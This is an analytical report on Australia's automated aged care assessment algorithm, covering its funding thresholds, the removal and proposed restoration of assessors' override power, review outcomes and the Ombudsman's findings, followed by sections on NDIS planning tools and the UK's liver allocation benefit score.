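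Suppose Joan, who is 84, can feed herself but cannot shop, cook or shower alone. She scores 25 out of 48 for functional independence and 22 for needs met, and she has no significant compounding factors. This puts her in level 4, with $29,696 a year. If the assessor had scored her one point lower on a single task, her functional independence score would have been 24 and she would have been in level 7, with $58,148, nearly twice as much. With significant compounding factors, the same point would have moved her from level 5 to level 8, a difference of more than $38,000 a year.

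The jump is this large because the table divides people by unmet need more finely below 25 than above it. Between 25 and 29, everyone with a needs met score of 27 or less is in the same row. At 24 and below, the table separates out people with very low needs met scores, like Joan's, and gives them two levels more than people whose needs are largely met. A person with a needs met score of 30 who drops from 25 to 24 gains two levels instead of three. The department could use its own records to count how many people score close to these cutoffs.

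Elsewhere on the scale, large differences in function have no effect on their own. The lowest band covers half the functional scale, so a woman whose functional score falls from 24 to 5 stays at the same level unless her needs met score also falls or the software finds additional compounding factors.

Help from relatives also affects funding. A husband who does the cooking and lifting presumably raises his wife's needs met score. If she scores 20 for functional independence and has no significant compounding factors, she receives $39,697 with a needs met score of 30, compared with $58,148 with a score of 20. Directing public money to where help is missing is reasonable, but the wife's budget then depends on her husband staying well, and the questions about carers can offset this by one level at most. The English formulas had a similar problem with people who lived with a carer.

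### A separate algorithm for the queue

Joan gets no money from her level until the government allocates her a place. A separate algorithm decides her priority category, and the Rules also provide for a factor based on how long people have been waiting. So a person can be given an accurate level and still wait unreasonably long.

HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reported that people in their nineties had learned they could wait a year, and that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said he was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities, and ordered a review. He has not conceded a similar problem with the funding levels.

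Deaths among people waiting for care are weaker evidence against the algorithm than they first appear. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites a finding by the television programme *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already found they needed. These deaths occurred before Support at Home began. An algorithm that orders a queue cannot create places, and some very old people will die in any long queue. The algorithm would be at fault if it gave the wrong people low priority, but the total number of deaths does not show whether it did.

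The delays start before the assessment. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national auditor (ANAO), found that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. By the time the money arrives, the assessment answers used to set it may be many months old.

### How the department built the tool

In February 2021 a royal commission into aged care recommended a single programme and a single assessment to replace the existing ones. In response, the department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool. In April 2023 it began a three-month trial of the tool, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments, and it planned to use the results to design the funding levels.

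A trial of this kind records what people can do and what problems they have, but not how much care they need, so a designer has to get that from somewhere else. Idaho used what Medicaid had once paid for similar people. In Australia, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts looked at the answers and scored how much support someone would need. This at least avoids building old underfunding directly into the new formula. But experts disagree, and their scores are still a proxy for need, because nobody checked them against what happened to people who received that amount of care.

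The department asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the trial data were fit for building a classification system. The consultants found that three instruments, the two incontinence scales and the Geriatric Depression Scale, had each been completed by under 3% of people in the trial, or fewer than about 660 people. They thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for taking the tests, which makes sense, since an assessor has no reason to measure incontinence in someone who is continent. A few hundred records may be enough to estimate the effect of one problem, but they would be much less useful for estimating the combined effect of incontinence, depression and a tired carer, which is the kind of combination that compounding factors are supposed to capture.

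The shortage of cognitive tests is harder to explain away. In the first half of the trial, very few people took these tests, which included the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, designed for Aboriginal people. The department noticed and reminded assessors partway through that the tests were important. In answers it later prepared for assessment organisations, it ruled out overrides for First Nations people and suggested using culturally appropriate instruments instead. But the trial had gathered little evidence in its early months from the Kimberley assessment, the main instrument of that kind.

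Taylor Fry reviewed the data, not the model that the department would build from them. It assumed that the classification would run alongside ordinary funding assessments in 2024–25, and considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. It did not assess whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It understood that the department would decide this after substantial testing, and urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion or act on it without further validation.

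So the review is not evidence for or against the way the tool now operates. The department's October 2025 messages for assessment organisations still relied on the trial. They included a prepared question about how anyone could know that the algorithm would reach the correct outcome without assessors' clinical judgement, and the answer began with the 22,000 assessments. A large sample helps to estimate a formula's weights, but it cannot show that the formula gives people enough care if nobody in the sample was followed up. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the tool in 2026, also concluded that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of it, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*.

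The published formula was also incomplete. In October 2025 a department official wrote that the model was not a "black box" and that independent experts could examine it, but explained that the Rules set out only the two scores, not the regression equations behind the compounding factors. A regression equation gives each answer a weight and adds the results, much as Idaho's formula did with dollars. Joan could therefore use the published table to check everything except the answer that might move her up a level. The Rules name the University of Wollongong study from which the department must derive its method for judging compounding factors in nursing homes, but they name no such study for home care.

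### The alleged errors

People with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the body, have some of the most persuasive complaints. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called the system "not just flawed" and described harm to people with the disease. The charity's evidence comes from the people it supports, so it cannot show how often the system errs. The system could fail them because, like Ben in the earlier example, they have needs that one assessment cannot capture, and theirs keep growing during the months in the queue. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for the disease, which shortens the wait but does not change the method for setting the level.

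The Rules make special provision for progressive illness only when funding equipment and home alterations. If someone has a listed condition that will get worse, the department can approve these from documents, without another full assessment. For the ongoing care budget, the September 2025 Rules allowed this only for people who had already been on the end-of-life pathway, which requires a life expectancy of three months or less. Someone with a year or two of steady decline ahead would not yet qualify to have their care budget approved this way.

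Open Forum's article raises a different concern, that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive and safety needs because its funding may be systematically lower than experts would have set. This is a hypothesis, but the published table gives it some support. A man with dementia might be physically strong and able to wash and dress himself, but leave the gas on. If he scores 42 or more for functional independence, he goes to CHSP however poor his memory is. If he scores between 35 and 41, he can reach level 1 at most. His confusion may lower his score, presumably through tasks such as handling money or taking medicines. Beyond that, his compounding factors together can raise him by only one level, whether he has only mild memory loss or has severe dementia, incontinence and an exhausted wife.

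The problem seems to be that he needs supervision more than help with washing. A scale built around tasks measures that need poorly. HelloCare reported that the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine had called the tool "unsafe". Geriatricians are well placed to recognise such a gap, but their society's judgement doesn't show how many people are affected.

Open Forum's article also argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly right, because most people are assessed with only some of the instruments, and when a formula adds scores, one that is too high can offset one that is too low. Joan's case suggests a more serious danger, which is that even one small uncorrected mistake near a threshold can move a person by three levels.

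Other complaints come from people who were assigned less support than they had before. The person who started the petition describes a partner with a brain tumour who needs physiotherapy to keep standing and walking. The partner was on level 3 of four in the old scheme and was moved to level 3 of eight after reassessment, which the petitioner calls a fraction of the earlier support. The two levels are not equivalent, so the partner's support was cut even though the level number stayed the same. This one family's account cannot show which level was closer to the partner's needs.

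The few available figures count complaints rather than errors. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*, a page of news reports, refers to hundreds of older people who say they have been downgraded, while the minister insisted in March 2026 that complaints were minimal. In a programme this size, both could be true. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reported that requests for review had risen nearly sixfold. The rise is hard to dismiss, but it could reflect publicity or the loss of any chance to resolve disagreements with the assessor, as well as a higher error rate. Many people who received too little will also never have asked for a review. Measuring the error rate would require reassessing a random sample of everyone assessed, including people who did not complain.

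### The department's defence

The department's main argument for the algorithm is consistency. It told assessment organisations that the algorithm ensures people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same funding. It says assessors still use clinical judgement when they choose instruments and complete the questions, and only the step from answers to funding level is automatic. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department also objects to the term AI and calls the tool a "classification algorithm" that applies the published criteria.

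This argument is serious because more than 100,000 people are waiting, and an assessor who raised the level of every client she liked would leave less for strangers. The earlier Dutch and English examples show that this kind of unfairness happens and is hard for the people involved to notice.

The department tends to blame the assessor when a result is wrong. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said this had "missed the point". She was right that correct answers can still produce a bad level, as the table shows for a strong man with dementia. But input errors also happen, and the formula's steep thresholds magnify their effect. The department's papers from October 2025 describe a way for officials to request corrections within 42 days. HelloCare nonetheless reported that, until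 June 2026, the only remedy for a mistake in a finished assessment was a formal review of up to 90 days. Under the new arrangement, assessors can go back and fix genuine mistakes.

The two parts of the defence do not fit together well. If assessors' entries often cause wrong results, then two assessors could visit Joan in the same week and place her three levels apart. The algorithm guarantees the same level for the same answers, but it cannot ensure that different assessors record the same answers for the same person, which is what consistency means to that person. UA.News also reports that the Ombudsman's investigation found the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

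Assessors who cannot change a result also have a reason to change the answers that produce it. An assessor who is sure that Joan needs more help, and knows where the threshold is, can record that she has slightly more difficulty using the bathroom than first appeared. Lipsky's hospital doctors did something similar with their admission lists. No published evidence shows how often this happens in Australia, and the department's promised monitoring of results would not easily detect it, because the altered answers would look like ordinary ones.

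### What nobody has measured

Open Forum's article reports that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them afterwards. This is the largest gap in the evidence. Without such studies, critics cannot say what share of the levels is too low, nor can the department show that the levels are right.

Two assessors could separately assess the same people to show how often the level depends on who visits. Researchers could also follow people at each level for about a year and record falls, hospital admissions, moves into nursing homes, and help that relatives had to provide because no one else did. If people just above a threshold fared much worse than people just below it, that would suggest their budgets were too small. Joan's threshold would be a good place to look, since people who score 24 and 25 have nearly the same abilities but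 may have very different budgets.

Counting the services people buy would be cheaper but could mislead. Head Topics reports that people pay between 5% and 80% of the cost of some services themselves, which may discourage them from getting care in time. The petitioner's household lives on a pension of $900 a fortnight and gives up physiotherapy when it has no money left for its share of the cost. Researchers who looked only at spending might conclude that the partner did not need physiotherapy. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the assessment tool, long waits, co-payments and rising prices as causes of faster decline among older people. A study would have to separate these causes before attributing any one person's decline to the algorithm.

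## Removing and restoring the assessor's override in Australia

Guidance from May 2025 allowed Australian assessors to adjust a result they thought was wrong. On 31 October, the day before Support at Home began, the department published a new edition of its assessment manual that ended the practice for ongoing home care. Opposition senators, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the government have since proposed ways to restore some of this power.

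### How the department withdrew the power

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing limited the override, according to papers it released under freedom-of-information law. An assessor could still replace the software's result to recommend a short-term service, such as restorative care, transition care or end-of-life care. She could also replace it to recommend a nursing home, unless she was also recommending ongoing home support. For ongoing care at home, she had to accept the level the software produced. The department specifically told assessors not to use the override to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

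Under these exceptions, an assessor who thinks that Joan's $29,696 a year will not keep her safe at home may recommend a nursing home but not a larger home budget. Joan can refuse the nursing home, but refusing does not get her a higher level. Yet one aim of the new programme was to help more people stay at home, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* in the Hindustan Times.

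The department called the change a clarification, but its briefing notes seem to describe a reduction. Officials wrote that the permitted circumstances were "now limited" and prepared an answer for anyone who complained that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The organisations that employ assessors had little time to object, because managers planned to tell them by phone on the day the manual came out and hold a brief meeting the following week. Aged Care Guide reported that Senate hearings later revealed the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the assessment tool, told reporters of her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

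The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases, so a legal instruction, rather than the software, restricted its use. Assessors who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. If the department kept the reasons entered before November 2025, it could check whether assessors disagreed with the software more often about people with dementia or motor neurone disease. More frequent disagreement would not prove that the software was wrong about these groups, but it would be a reason to review their assessments.

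### Whether the delegate has anything to decide

In law, the level is awarded by an assessment delegate, a person with legal authority to make these decisions, and not by the software. The delegate approves access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decides the level under section 78. The decision about the level must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules sets out the criteria. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argued that these criteria are prescriptive and do not allow a delegate to approve any ongoing level except the software's.

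If that is right, the delegate is like a clerk who must issue a licence to everyone who meets the conditions, but can check whether each applicant meets them. The delegate can check Joan's two scores, but not her compounding factors, because the Rules leave out their equations. A lawyer could argue that the delegate should judge those factors herself and treat the software's answer as advice, but the department treated it as final for these factors too.

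Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, agreed in his report of 26 October 2026 that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that this applies to decisions on eligibility, funding and priority. Assessors still help prepare the person's support plan and can approve certain services, but only within the limits of the automated result.

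The department has not disclosed the legal advice behind its position, and it withheld much of the email discussion under exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation. The released emails show officials settling points about the override on 14 October 2025, and one of them writing five days later that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". Anderson harshly criticised this preparation, saying in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* that officials had drawn up a set of laws without understanding important parts of it, and might still not understand them. The dates fit his criticism. In May, assessors had guidance that let them adjust results. The minister made the Rules in September, and the department aligned the manual with them on the last day before the launch.

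Once officials believed that the Rules forbade overrides, they could hardly tell assessors to keep using them. But the minister who made the Rules could presumably amend them to give delegates some discretion. The legal argument therefore explains what the manual says without showing that the policy behind it is good.

### Changing the answers

Since June 2026, assessors have been able to reopen a finished assessment and correct genuine mistakes. Correcting a single point could move Joan from level 4 to level 7 without anyone overruling the formula.

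Reopening the assessment does not help the physically strong man with dementia who leaves the gas on. His answers are accurate, but the formula gives him a low level. His assessor could raise it only by replacing a true answer with a false one. Reopening the assessment may make that more tempting, because she now sees the result before she edits. It could also make false answers easier to detect. If the system keeps both versions, an auditor can check whether the edits cluster around the thresholds and nearly always raise funding.

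### Asking for a review

An older person who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the notice to request a review in writing. Only they or a registered supporter can make the request. Aged Care Guide reported that, around the middle of 2026, the department had finalised 606 of 989 requests.

| Outcome of finalised requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
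| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| No published outcome | 65 |

Reviewers therefore affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59% of those. That is close to the 62% in Idaho, and the same caution applies. Changed decisions made up only 22% of all finalised requests. The totals also do not show how many of the changes increased someone's funding, or by how much.

More than half of the finalised requests were withdrawn or failed for lack of standing. Someone might withdraw because an assessor had already fixed the problem, which would count in the system's favour, or because they were too ill to go on, which would count against it. The published total doesn't separate these cases. Some of the people without standing may have been sons and daughters who had not registered as supporters. If so, the department could prevent many of these failures by explaining the requirement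 more clearly in its notices.

Few people ask for a review. The department says assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, 989 requests over about eight months would be less than 1% of assessments. One explanation, according to the Hindustan Times article, is that people often do not know the reasoning behind their scores and find the process cumbersome and stressful. The low rate could also mean that most people were content. The article also reports a 50% rise in requests for help to the Older Persons Advocacy Network.

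A reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules as the original delegate. The reviewer can find that the assessor scored Joan wrongly, but if every answer is accurate, the reviewer has to confirm level 4. If so, most of the 132 changes came from new or corrected answers, which gives some support to the department's claim that assessors' entries cause wrong results. People whose answers were accurate but whose level was still too low may then have gone through a review that could not help them.

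### Referring a case to someone else

In July 2026 the government announced an escalation route, which lets an assessor refer to the department a result she considers wrong. Its main advantage over a review is that the older person does not have to start it, so someone too ill to write a letter can still benefit if the assessor notices the problem.

The route is fairly narrow. EconoTimes describes it as a process for complex cases, and UA.News reports that Anderson doubted it was sufficient. The official who receives the case has usually not met the person, and may have no more legal freedom than the assessor. If section 81-10 sets the level, everyone who applies it is bound by the result. An official in Canberra could then notice a mistaken answer or ask for another assessment, but could not award level 6 to someone whose scores lead to level 4 unless the government also changed the Rules.

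On 16 October 2026 the government announced a further route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, fourteen months after assessors lost the override. How much it helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. In Idaho, an undefined "health and safety" test left participants unable to tell what they had to prove.

Someone with motor neurone disease who loses the use of another limb while waiting for care would have a good claim to be an exception, but the man with dementia would not, because dementia is among the most common reasons for needing aged care. If the formula gives too little weight to supervision, it does so for everyone like him. Officials would have to turn most of these people away or use a process meant for rare cases to handle many ordinary ones. Changing the formula would be a better remedy.

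First Nations people have a separate reason to want a remedy, because the department ruled out overrides on their behalf in its briefing notes. The day before the October announcement, Parliament passed legislation creating an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Aged Care Commissioner from July 2027. According to Xinhua's *Australian gov't to establish first dedicated commissioner for Indigenous aged care* (2026), the commissioner will bring the concerns of Indigenous elders to regulators and the government. This could lead to better questions or a better formula, but it would not let the commissioner change an individual elder's result.

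### The bill to restore the override

Political pressure grew during the first half of 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, an automated scheme that had wrongly calculated welfare debts. In June the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) said the bill could force one of the more significant reversals of the government's reforms.

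The Greens and an independent senator, David Pocock, co-sponsored the bill with the Coalition. The Senate passed it on 2 July, according to the Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor party has a majority. GC News' *Human touch back in care* described the Senate vote as a step towards possible protection. Assessors still had no override power when the Ombudsman published his report in late October.

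The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result if she believed the tool had underestimated the person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. HelloCare (2026) adds that notices would have to explain how the tool was used and that anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment.

Restoring the assessor's override is the remedy that deals most directly with facts the formula leaves out. An assessor who smelled gas in the kitchen could act on it that day. She could also raise the person's priority, which matters because a higher care level doesn't help someone who is still waiting for a place.

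As Aged Care Insite describes the override, though, assessors can raise a person's level but cannot lower it, even if they think it is too high. Each use will therefore add to spending or to the queue. How much it adds overall depends on how often assessors use it. According to the Hindustan Times article, one level is worth between about $5,300 and $20,000 a year. Raising 10,000 people by one level would therefore cost between $53 million and $200 million a year, which is under half of one per cent of the $44 billion that the government says it spends on aged care. Raising 100,000 people could cost $2 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has measured how often assessors would disagree with the tool.

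The right to reassessment also lengthens the queue for assessments, which was already long, because every repeat visit takes an assessor away from someone still waiting for a first visit. Parliament could limit the delay by letting assessors use existing records to change old results when the facts are clear.

Supporters of the bill can cite more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes that Ageing Australia says it has collected. Ageing Australia has a financial interest because it represents care providers, whose income rises with their clients' budgets. Its examples can still show that the tool makes mistakes that assessors recognise, but not how often it makes them.

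### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson began his investigation in April 2026. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). Anderson concluded in his report that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he made ten recommendations.

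Much of the report concerns secrecy. Anderson found that the public could not work out from the available information how an assessor's entries produced a result. He called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. The first called for a way to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. The second called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

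The department had been aware of the issue. The official who denied in October 2025 that the model was a black box was discussing recommendation 17.1. The department published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before Anderson's report. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce assessment results. That is a good practical test, because if an outsider who has all of Joan's answers cannot calculate her level, neither Joan nor her lawyer can check whether the software got it right.

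Anderson also criticised the department's supervision of the organisations that carry out assessments. The department had not enforced the quality controls in their contracts, and Socialmag reports that it made too little use of complaints to find faults in the system. For example, several complaints about the assessments of people with the same disease would give the department good reason to check how the formula treats everyone who has it.

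The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 live trials of 2023 and the assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to change the classification algorithm. Anderson objected that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation. This matters because assessors could adjust a result for at least part of that time, so the records do not show what happens when no one can correct the software. The department had tested the questions but not a binding result, which may also explain why senators heard that the algorithm had never had a trial while the department pointed to thousands of them.

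The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports Anderson as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, which is consistent with this if he meant many of the outcomes people had brought to his attention. One family told him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Cases like hers are a reason to give somebody the power to intervene, whatever the overall error rate, but the rate affects what else should be done. An override might be enough if the tool is wrong about one person in fifty, for scattered reasons. But if it is wrong about a third of people with dementia, assessors would have to override it constantly, and the department should replace that part of the formula.

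Anderson recommended an independent clinical evaluation, which could help settle this. He also called for a full review of the assessment laws and the rules behind the algorithm, better explanations of how to appeal, and stronger audits. His central recommendation was that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

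This test differs from the one in the Senate's bill. Anderson's version could in principle lower a result as well as raise it, because a result can be clinically inappropriate if it is too high or too low. The "best interests" part is harder to limit. A larger budget is in almost everyone's interests, so a delegate who considered only the person being assessed would have little reason to refuse one. Parliament would need to say how delegates should weigh that person's interests against those of the people still waiting.

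Some of the assessors who would use the override are not clinicians, and the department had not checked the qualifications of all those who are supposed to be clinicians. Letting assessors overrule the tool on clinical grounds makes sense only if the department first finds out which of them are clinicians.

### The government's reply and the Senate committee

The department "noted" the recommendation on override without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process. It repeated that funding is limited and that standard rules help to distribute it consistently and fairly. Mark Butler, the health minister, and Sam Rae, the aged care minister, went a little further, saying they had heard that the system "isn't always getting it right" and would consider the report carefully. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority,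 and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

Ruston said that the government had ignored the lessons of Robodebt. The comparison works well for transparency and monitoring, where Anderson found failures, but less well for legality. Robodebt raised debts without a proper legal basis, whereas the aged care tool applies rules that the minister made, and the complaint is that those rules stop anyone from correcting it. A court enforcing the law strictly could therefore have ended Robodebt but might well uphold Joan's level 4.

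In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. Head Topics reports that the committee asked the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. The committee thought the tools frequently underestimated people's needs. Its chair, Penny Allman-Payne, belongs to the Greens, who had co-sponsored the override bill, so the report adds more political support than independent evidence for the proposal.

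The committee was also dissatisfied with a recent mechanism for giving priority to people with complex needs. According to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, critics said it lacked flexibility during assessment, and officials were already reviewing it. An assessor can make a correction during her visit, while a separate process requires her to submit the case and someone else to read it, a delay that matters to someone whose health is failing.

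Rae's reply was mainly about money and supply. He said Labor had doubled the aged care budget since 2022 and providers had been slower than expected to meet the demand for home packages. Rebekha Sharkie, a minor-party member of parliament, had pointed out that the government spent $1.4 billion less than planned in the previous financial year. She cited the providers' association, which said its members could have served 30,000 more people.

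This dispute affects the case for strict rules because the department defends a binding formula partly by arguing that money is short. If $1.4 billion went unspent, money was not the immediate limit that year, and some overrides could have gone ahead without taking funds from anyone. But if Rae is right that providers could not keep up, a higher level would have given some people a larger budget with no care workers available to hire, or moved them ahead of others competing for the same workers.

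### Computer-generated plans for disabled people

Australia is preparing a similar system for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Davy reports that the scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that would generate a budget after staff assess a person's needs, and that many people fear "robo-planning". Staff would assess needs through an interview called the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). Software would then turn the results into a plan, and staff would have no power to amend it.

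A participant could still appeal to a tribunal, which could send the plan back to the agency but could not reset the funding itself. Hearing officers in Idaho had much the same limit. Sending a plan back works better for errors in the assessment than for errors in the formula. If an assessor underestimates how much help a man needs at night, a second assessor can record his needs correctly, and his budget rises. But if both assessors describe him accurately and the formula allows too little for seizures that come without warning, a new assessment would produce the same budget, so he could win his appeal and still have no more support.

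A reasonable argument for the limit is that a tribunal that sets budgets one at a time mostly helps people who can find a lawyer and endure a hearing, and may leave them with more than others with the same needs. Sending a case back keeps everyone under one formula, but this is fair only if somebody is required to fix the formula when the same fault keeps appearing. The Idaho court eventually ordered such a fix, and participants there are still waiting for it.

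In 2024, Parliament amended the scheme's law to let the agency calculate the new budgets from an assessment of needs. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* sets out the aims and operation of a further bill from 2026. Davy describes the planning tools as something the scheme is still moving towards, so the agency has a chance to do what the aged care department did not. It could run the software alongside its human planners for a year, record every disagreement, and find out which was right before it takes away the planners' power to change a plan.

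## Allocating donor livers by expected life-years in the United Kingdom

Until 20 March 2018, the local transplant centre received the first offer of a donor liver, and its doctors generally gave it to the sickest patient of the right size and blood group. That day NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the United Kingdom, launched the National Liver Offering Scheme. It now uses a computer formula to rank patients across the country, and offers most livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria to named patients in that order. Before the launch, statisticians compared the patients the formula would have selected with those doctors had chosen.

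A liver that goes to one patient is lost to everyone else on the waiting list, whereas a government can raise a home-care budget. *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*, a statement from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, reports that 584 adults were on the active list in March 2025. Any rule for choosing among them will leave some patients worse off, so complaints from those patients don't prove that the rule is wrong.

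### Two survival curves

The computer ranks patients by their Transplant Benefit Score, which combines two predictions. One is how long the patient would live without a transplant, and the other is how long the patient would live with the particular liver on offer. Each prediction is a survival curve, which gives the share of similar patients still alive at each later date. The area under the curve up to five years is the average time such patients live during those five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, defines the score as the difference between the two areas:

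score = area under the curve with this liver − area under the curve without a transplant

In symbols, if S(t) is the predicted chance of being alive after t years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_without(t) dt

Published scores appear to be in days, so the most anyone could gain is about 1,826.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the score now uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. Those about the patient include age, type of liver disease, blood tests such as bilirubin and sodium, kidney support and earlier abdominal surgery. For people with liver cancer, they also include the number and size of the tumours. Those about the donor include age, cause of death and diabetes. Because donors differ, every patient gets a new score for every liver. The score is given to five decimal places, which prevents ties but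 is far more precise than the predictions can support.

The curves come from Cox models, a standard method in medical statistics. A Cox model starts with a baseline curve and raises or lowers the risk of death for each of the patient's characteristics. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the first waiting-list model used 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012. Doctors had usually transplanted the sickest patients first, so those patients dropped out of the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. This would have made waiting look safer than it was, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

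### How the horizon changes the ranking

Suppose Maya, 30, and George, 65, both match the same liver. The table shows the average number of years that patients like them would live in each period (the figures are invented).

| Period | Maya with liver | Maya without | Maya's gain | George with liver | George without | George's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
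| Years 6–10 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| After year 10 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Lifetime | 24.4 | 2.9 | 21.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

With a five-year horizon, George gains 3.3 years, a score of about 1,200 days, and Maya gains 1.9 years, or about 690 days, so George gets the offer. With a lifetime horizon, Maya gains 21.5 years and George gains 11, so she gets it. Both rankings use the same predictions, but the five-year ranking leaves out the 19.6 years that Maya would gain after year five.

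A slightly longer horizon would not have helped Maya. Over ten years, George's expected gain is still larger, at 6.8 years to her 5.5, because he would almost certainly have died soon without the liver, while some patients like Maya would have lived for several years without one. Her gain overtakes his only when the horizon is long enough for his own life expectancy to limit his gain.

The designers seem to have chosen the five-year cap because of the data available, rather than on ethical grounds. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the designers' explanation that data for that period "were readily available" and data for longer periods were not. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the cap understated what younger patients would gain, and that a long wait could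 deprive them of a career or a family.

Even with complete data, there is a reason to prefer George. The score compares a transplant today with no transplant, but Maya's alternative may be a transplant next year. If she can safely wait and he can't, giving him this liver might save both of them. The argument weakens if patients like George keep arriving, because Maya then waits until she is as close to death as they are.

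### What the simulation predicted

The statisticians tested three rules using data on 1,287 people who joined the waiting list in 2013 and 629 donors from that year. The first rule gave each liver to the patient in greatest need, meaning the one with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant. The second gave it to the patient with the longest predicted survival after a transplant. The third gave it to the patient whose predicted survival would increase most with a transplant.

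| Rule | Died or became too ill | Patient-years of expected survival |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors actually did | 93 | 4,581 |
| Greatest need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Greatest benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule won, and NHS Blood and Transplant told hospitals that it could save 45 more lives a year. But the need rule saved just as many people and added 606 patient-years, 89% of the benefit rule's 681. Predicting survival after transplant, the scheme's main novelty, added only 75 patient-years among nearly 1,300 people.

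The forecast of 45 lives was probably too high as well, because the simulation included livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. The real scheme leaves those livers to the transplant centres to allocate.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the scheme, evaluated it after two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly, patients lived longer from the day they joined it, and survival after transplant had not worsened. But these results come from comparing one period with another, and the country had switched to the new score and to a single national list on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or better measurement of need, accounts for much of the improvement.

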